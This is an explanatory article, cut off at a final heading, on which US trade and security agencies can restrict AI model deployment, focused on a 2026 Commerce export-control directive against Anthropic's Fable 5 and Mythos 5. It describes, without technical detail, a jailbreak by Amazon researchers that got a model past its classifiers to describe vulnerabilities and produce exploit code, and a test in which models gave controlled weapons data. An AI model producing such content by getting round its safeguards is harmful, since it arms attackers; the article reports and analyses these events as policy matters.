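# AI deployment decisions made by trade and national security agencies

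## Which agencies can stop an AI model from being deployed?

Deploying an AI model means making it available for use, whether to a few chosen customers or to the public. In the United States, the company that built a model has usually decided alone when to deploy it. In 2026 the federal government began to take part in this decision for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. On June 12 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

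The Commerce Department acted under a trade law. The federal bodies with some power to interrupt a release are mostly trade, defense and intelligence agencies, whose legal task is to protect the state against adversaries. Governments usually handle cars and medicines through a different kind of agency.

### What a safety regulator is

A safety regulator is an agency with a statutory duty to prevent products from harming users and the public. It publishes the standards it applies and can choose among remedies of varying severity, and a company that disagrees can appeal. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars. Its staff crash cars carrying test dummies into walls, share the data with the public, and set national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. When a part is defective,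 NHTSA can demand records from the maker, press for a voluntary recall, order a mandatory one, or seek fines, and the maker can fight a recall order in court. A recall over one airbag doesn't stop the maker from selling its other cars.

No federal agency has the job of stopping frontier models from being deployed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 to set up voluntary government testing before release, disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes that disclaimer but argues that the administration has built a licensing regime in practice.

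The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, is probably the closest thing to a safety regulator. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, explains how far the FTC's existing powers could extend. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A reckless model release might meet that test, and the FTC has already won settlements that made companies delete models developed with illegally collected data. The Institute still thought the FTC was unlikely to end up licensing models. The commission has traditionally dealt with consumer fraud and data security, not with risks such as weapons development.

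The European Union created its AI Office for this purpose. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the published EU AI Act, the office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. RUSI considers the contrast with American practice the central issue.

### The security instruments

The United States has no office dedicated to stopping AI models from being deployed. It instead has a collection of laws about foreign adversaries and national defense, none of which Congress wrote with AI models in mind.

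| Instrument | Agency | Statute | Trigger | Remedy | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in Commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | An item may reach a country, person or use that threatens US security or foreign policy | A license requirement, by public rule or by letter to one company; penalties for violations | Commerce hears appeals on licenses; the statute excludes ordinary court review, leaving constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded its powers |
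| Information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules | An office within BIS | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, through Executive Order 13873 of 2019 | A deal involves technology from a foreign adversary and poses an undue or unacceptable risk | A ban or conditions, on one deal or a whole class | Federal courts |
| Defense supply chain exclusion | Secretary of Defense | Title 10, section 3252; a sister law, title 41, section 4713, covers all agencies | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a supplier's product in a government system | Exclusion of the supplier from the contracts concerned | Under section 3252, no court review once the secretary limits disclosure; under section 4713, the federal appeals court in Washington |
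| Foreign investment review | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury | Defense Production Act, section 721 | A foreign investor buys into a US business | Conditions on the deal; the president can block or unwind it | Courts cannot review the president's decision, only the fairness of the process |
| Covered List of banned equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), after a finding by a security agency or Congress | Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019; Secure Equipment Act of 2021 | Communications equipment or a service poses an unacceptable security risk | No federal subsidies; no approval for new equipment, which keeps it off the US market | Federal appeals courts |
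| Defense Production Act | The president, who delegates to Commerce, Defense and others | Defense Production Act of 1950 | A need of the "national defense", broadly defined | Orders to put some contracts first, allocation of materials, demands for information | Federal courts |

Export controls have affected AI models the most so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists more than 3,000 items that need a license for export, in some cases only to certain countries. Its rules define "item" and "export" broadly. Software and data can be items, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". BIS can also skip public rulemaking by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. The Institute for Law & AI cites an August 26, 2022 letter that barred the chipmaker Nvidia from selling certain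 chips to China and Russia without a license because BIS saw a risk of military use. A general rule on AI chips followed in October.

The legal basis for these letters is a finding that an activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to an analysis in Just Security. Commerce had used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China before it used them for models. The officials who run the system weigh the risk that adversaries will get technology that gives them military capabilities against the risk that, with too much control, American firms will lose sales and foreign buyers will develop substitutes. William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at Commerce, describes this tradeoff in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. The officials do not weigh harm to Americans who use the product.

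The ICTS rules instead cover foreign technology entering the United States. They rest on a statute that lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Commerce used the rules in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could plausibly use them against a Chinese model, but not against an American model merely because the model is dangerous. Their application to foreign models is also uncertain, because the statute exempts "informational materials" and nobody has settled whether an AI model qualifies.

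CFIUS and the FCC have less direct authority over AI deployment. CFIUS looks at who owns a company. The Institute for Law & AI counted six deals that presidents blocked on CFIUS's recommendation between 2012 and 2024. All six involved a Chinese investor, and in three the target made semiconductors or the machines that produce them. A foreign stake in an AI developer could let the committee set conditions, but a release by an American-owned developer would not. The FCC's list mostly covers telecommunications hardware and cameras. It also includes Kaspersky's security software, so it can cover software, but the FCC cannot add a product on its own judgment.

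Under a supply chain exclusion, the Secretary of Defense can bar a supplier from government contracts for sensitive systems when an adversary might tamper with its product, but the supplier can still sell to everyone else. In 2026, however, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

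The Defense Production Act is the oldest of the six, and its scope is the least clear. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the president could make factories put defense orders first. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on it to make developers report how they trained their largest models, who held them, and how the models did in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction. The Institute thought that argument legally weak but conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual, because earlier surveys under the act had each covered an industry at a single moment.

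The government would have to use the act creatively to hold back a model. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The Institute called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use, and no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

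None of these instruments lets an agency bar an American company from offering a model to American customers because the model is too dangerous. In 2024 the Institute asked whether existing powers could add up to a full licensing system for frontier models, and its short answer was "no". It also rated new uses of export controls on AI as likely in the near future, and that forecast proved correct. The June 2026 directive cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too, but only as a side effect of an order about foreigners.

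### Weights and API access

Whether an export rule covers a model depends partly on the form in which the developer deploys it. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them can run the model without its developer, so officials worry about theft by foreign adversaries and about insiders at AI companies, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports.

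Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send text to the server, which runs the model and returns only the reply. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close an account within minutes. A developer can't do any of this with published weights, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

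Export law was developed for goods and documents that cross borders, and it applies fairly well to privately held weights. Commerce can put proprietary software on its control list and restrict it much like a physical product. But BIS's rules generally do not cover software that its maker has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Export controls therefore generally cannot restrict the publication of weights, even though it is the one form of deployment that nobody can undo.

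BIS could try to narrow that exemption, but it would face First Amendment objections. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they were prior restraints, or government bans on speech before it occurs. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the argument for controlling weights may be stronger, because weights only tell a computer what to do and humans can't read them. Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still consider restrictions on open release or API access to be prior restraints, and they argue that any agency's authority over models must come from Congress.

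Export controls fit API access least well, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a provider has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The Commerce Department nevertheless extended export controls both to models and to providing access to them, which the law firm Mayer Brown called unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

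### The testers inside Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models but cannot forbid anything. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with a mission that included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Even then it had no power to compel anyone, and leading developers shared details of their models with it by agreement.

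Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change of name and purpose on June 3, 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The new mandate kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, but directed the tests at capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI work that has little to do with protecting users, which is to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The mandate does not include public safety or individual rights. CAISI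 can still find that a model is dangerous, but it has little reason under the mandate to look for dangers to the model's own users that have no bearing on national security.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the 2025 mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the agreements with developers remain voluntary.

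The center is small for its workload. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 it hired a director and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center still releases some work, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. ABC News's statement that the center no longer publishes its research is therefore a little too broad. In August, members of Congress had asked more narrowly about the sudden end of its public reports on how safely certain AI systems perform.

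Control over the center has been shifting toward the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Some House members want to establish the center in law instead. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) keeps the center inside NIST and renames it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

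Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI, whose job is to test models, as only peripherally involved when the government intervened that June. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, but in Transformer's account the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president.

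## Why did the Commerce Department put Anthropic's models under export controls in June 2026?

Commerce imposed the controls one day after Amazon's chief executive told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Officials said the flaw was serious and Anthropic refused to deal with it, while Anthropic said the flaw was minor and the government gave it 90 minutes and no details. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later, and the public still doesn't know exactly why.

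### The launch on June 9

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic held it back from general release. The company gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could patch their systems before hackers had comparable tools. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, and about 40 more American software companies followed, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) in Fortune.

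On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, and calls these requests a "safety margin". A minor bypass of the classifiers should give a user help only with requests in that margin, not with a real attack. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from a "universal" one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior.

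The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private groups and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the June 9 launch date several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, as reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The executive order on voluntary testing was a week old at the time, and agencies had until August to set up the process it called for.

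### June 11 and 12

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch and found a way around some of its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss another topic. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat of cyberattacks on banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

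Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has declined to discuss the calls.

On Friday morning Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. They asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes, a person close to the company told Cai and Haslett. Amodei joined three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the guardrails. He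 asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. At one point Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe further.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an individual license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026), but he did name a category of risk. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in the Miami Herald that officials feared military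 intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The export rules require this kind of risk, but Anthropic said the letter did not specify how it had arisen.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed online.

The administration may have wanted the models off the market for everyone, although its order was formally about foreigners and Americans lost access only as a side effect. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) includes a US official's later account of two phone calls that day. Lutnick called Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to say that the letter was coming. Amodei called back in the evening, having realized that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and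 Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's case in a post on X the next day. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Lawfare). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

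In its first statement, on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic wrote that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and that, in one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. The June 12 statement had not mentioned exploit code. The omission matters somewhat because defenders routinely look for flaws, while exploit code is closer to what an attacker needs.

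Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests are right, the jailbreak would have given a Chinese intelligence officer nothing that a Chinese model couldn't already provide.

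Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained, and that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that other leading models had the same problem.

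The administration has a better argument than Sacks's phrase about a weapon. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the jailbreak defeated the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted one. Haiku 4.5 may have the same weakness, but exploiting it would not expose anything comparable to Mythos. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, officials did not need to show that Amazon's researchers had extracted anything dangerous, because a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was enough if someone might exploit it further.

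That argument depends on how far the technique could be extended. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the particular flaw is more convincing, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself. All that is public of the NSA's assessment is one word from an anonymous official.

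### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then issued the controls "reluctantly". A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there was never any begging, or even asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

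The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so officials could well have spent hours on the phone and also set a 90-minute deadline. Neither side claims that Amodei agreed to take the model down. He wanted to see the evidence first, which officials regarded as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it had been given no real chance to respond. Herrera and Nolan's report that Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw makes Anthropic's complaint about a lack of details a little weaker.

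Officials were also surprised that Anthropic was resisting, because they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb. In an essay that same month, he had argued that the government should have the power to block a model when third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein points out that Amodei also asked in the essay for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic likewise said in its June 12 statement that it supported a power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but that this directive did not meet that standard.

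Several people on the government's side thought Anthropic's attitude was the main problem. One told Cai and Haslett that "the crux of the issue was the lack of seriousness", and that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official using the word "recklessness". If they are right, a company with the same model and the same flaw, but a more accommodating chief executive, would not have received a letter.

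### Other possible reasons

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. On June 13 a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

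A dispute over the Glasswing list gives the story some support. The Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the administration approved a list of 111 additional organizations for Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

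Concern about China explains the letter better than the jailbreak does. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and he restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Doubts about who the vetted partners were would explain why they had to lose Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not explain that by itself, because the partners were already using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

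Some people suspected the controls were revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to exclude the company. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Within two weeks, however, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which counts against the idea that officials were concerned only with Anthropic.

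These explanations can all be partly true. The sources agree that Amazon's warning set off the events of June 12. The earlier quarrels probably help explain why officials were so unwilling to give Amodei more time.

### From June 13 to June 30

Talks began the next day, Saturday, when Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief (Quartz, 2026). Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Monday's talks left the controls in place because officials still believed users could disable some of the guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

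Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no fix is known, so Anthropic could not have met this demand. By June 18 the two sides were working on a more achievable joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous enough to matter.

The Commerce Department first eased the controls on June 26, when Lutnick wrote in a letter to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners listed in the letter's annex no longer needed a license, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's own. Reuters put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100, according to The State of AI. Lutnick reserved the right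 to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government therefore restored some access to the less protected model first.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. That was 18 days after he imposed them, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1.

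In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

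Anthropic published its own, more detailed list:

- It would give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would assign staff to joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
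- It would work with the government and other companies toward a common, voluntary security standard.

Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing. But cooperation had been voluntary before June 12, and now Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises.

### What had changed?

The clearest technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company described no change to the underlying model.

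A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove that it had already resolved everything. CAISI, the testing unit inside Commerce, and the NSA both said the first changes were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved the result one by one. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick described this process as weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve" the model and to "ensure alignment across the US Government". He seems to have used "alignment" to mean agreement among the agencies, rather than its usual meaning in AI research, that a model behaves as people intend.

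Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that good, it's harder to understand why Commerce had to take the model off the market. Perhaps CAISI thought the system was strong as a whole but still wanted this particular vulnerability fixed. Both reports of CAISI's opinion are secondhand, so there is no way to tell.

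The public record doesn't show why the government considered the risk unacceptable on June 12 but acceptable on June 30. Axios noted after the partial release that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, and Lutnick's later reference to diversion risks did not explain this. The new classifier fixed one weakness that, according to Anthropic's evidence, was of very little use to attackers. Anthropic's commitments, which gave the government earlier access to future models and a say in how they are released, may have mattered more, especially as Lutnick made the models' continued availability depend on them.

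### Kessler's testimony and Michael's account

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026), and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off.

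Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that officials had relied on their own evaluation of what could happen if the model spread. When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI, another part of Commerce, handles such analysis.

Kessler did not say what CAISI had found or when. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the problem needed attention, but less than a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter. Cai and Haslett's account of that day mentions a check by the NSA but not one by CAISI. CAISI may have relied on testing from before the launch, since it already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but Anthropic says the government raised no objection after that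 testing.

The lack of a formal review also made the controls easier to impose than to lift. Officials imposed them in an afternoon without asking other departments to sign off, while lifting them took 18 days and the approval of several agency heads.

Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could make the next company come forward for voluntary testing. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose makers don't follow the executive order's process. This is an odd description of the June controls, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before releasing it.

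Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in October. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and is responsible for its relationship with AI companies. When an interviewer from The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

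Michael said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government found it had been jailbroken, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. The letter came more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so his figure is correct only if he was counting from a refusal later that afternoon.

Kessler and Michael gave different reasons for the same letter. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had evaluated the danger of the model spreading. Michael, like Sacks and the anonymous officials, said Anthropic came under controls because it would not do what the government asked. The export rules that Lutnick cited are about Kessler's reason. They deal with the risk that an item will reach a foreign military, so a company's refusal to cooperate matters only if it increases that risk.

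## Does export control law cover a model used over the internet?

Export control law probably doesn't cover a model used over the internet, judging by how Commerce read the law until June 2026. The law covers a model's weights and may cover some of its answers, but it fits ordinary use of a model on its developer's servers much less well. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that selling remote use of computers and software is generally not an export, and the House of Representatives had recently passed a bill to change that. However, the government has a serious counterargument, and courts have little legal room to reject it.

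### The grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Commerce can impose interim controls before it writes a regulation, such as by informing a company that it needs a license.

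The other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a section of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rules under the act. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item covered by the rules when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground involves weapons of mass destruction, the usual basis for such letters.

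Both powers apply only when an item that the law covers is exported, reexported or transferred. An intangible item usually has to be software or "technology". The act defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology, while BIS's rules use the word "required" instead. An export is a shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States. Deemed exports also count, but only for technology and source code.

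These definitions don't obviously cover a person in Toronto who types a question to Fable 5. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export was the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. Rozenshtein considered the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. The law applies differently to each.

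### The weights

Model weights are the easiest case because they are a file. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

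The military-intelligence rule applies to any item subject to BIS's rules, whether or not it's on that list. Those rules cover nearly everything located in the United States, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. Commerce would therefore have had a fairly ordinary case for requiring a license before Anthropic copied the weights of Mythos 5 to a data center overseas.

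A control on the weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, since they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that it would have affected employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Lutnick's letter also covered more than the weights. Mayer Brown says that if the controlled item was the model itself, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as technology. BIS's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. This is a gap in the argument, because information counts as technology under the act only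 in relation to some other item.

### Dangerous answers

If a user abroad asks a model for the design of a controlled radar component and gets a usable answer, that answer is information necessary for producing a controlled item. Export law classifies information by its content, so it doesn't matter that a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that existing law clearly can cover such answers.

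The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had done classification analyses for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Without jailbreaks, every model gave answers that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. They applied the State Department's rules on arms exports, not BIS's rules on civilian goods with military uses, but the definitions are similar.

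It is less clear who exports the model's answer. The foreign user receives it and so can't be the exporter. Just Security's article argues that the developer of a closed model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user got the answer through a jailbreak.

The exemption for public material applies to information as well as software, and many of a model's answers repeat public information. But a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. A reply to one user also isn't a publication just because anyone can open an account.

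The answers that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 included descriptions of vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were already known, so the rules probably wouldn't cover the descriptions. BIS controls technology for developing "intrusion software", but it exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The exploit code is more likely to be controlled, though that would depend on what it did and who received it.

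Even if that code was controlled, a foreigner wouldn't necessarily need a license to have Fable 5 summarize a contract. Rozenshtein argues that the government would need a preventive justification for banning all foreign access, based on Anthropic's safeguards being unable to reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest. This justification has some merit, because classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. If developers can't sort answers as they produce them, cutting off access is the only sure way to keep controlled ones from foreigners. The same reasoning would justify barring foreigners from almost any frontier model, since the Law Reform Institute got controlled information out of all four companies' models.

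### BIS's advice on remote use

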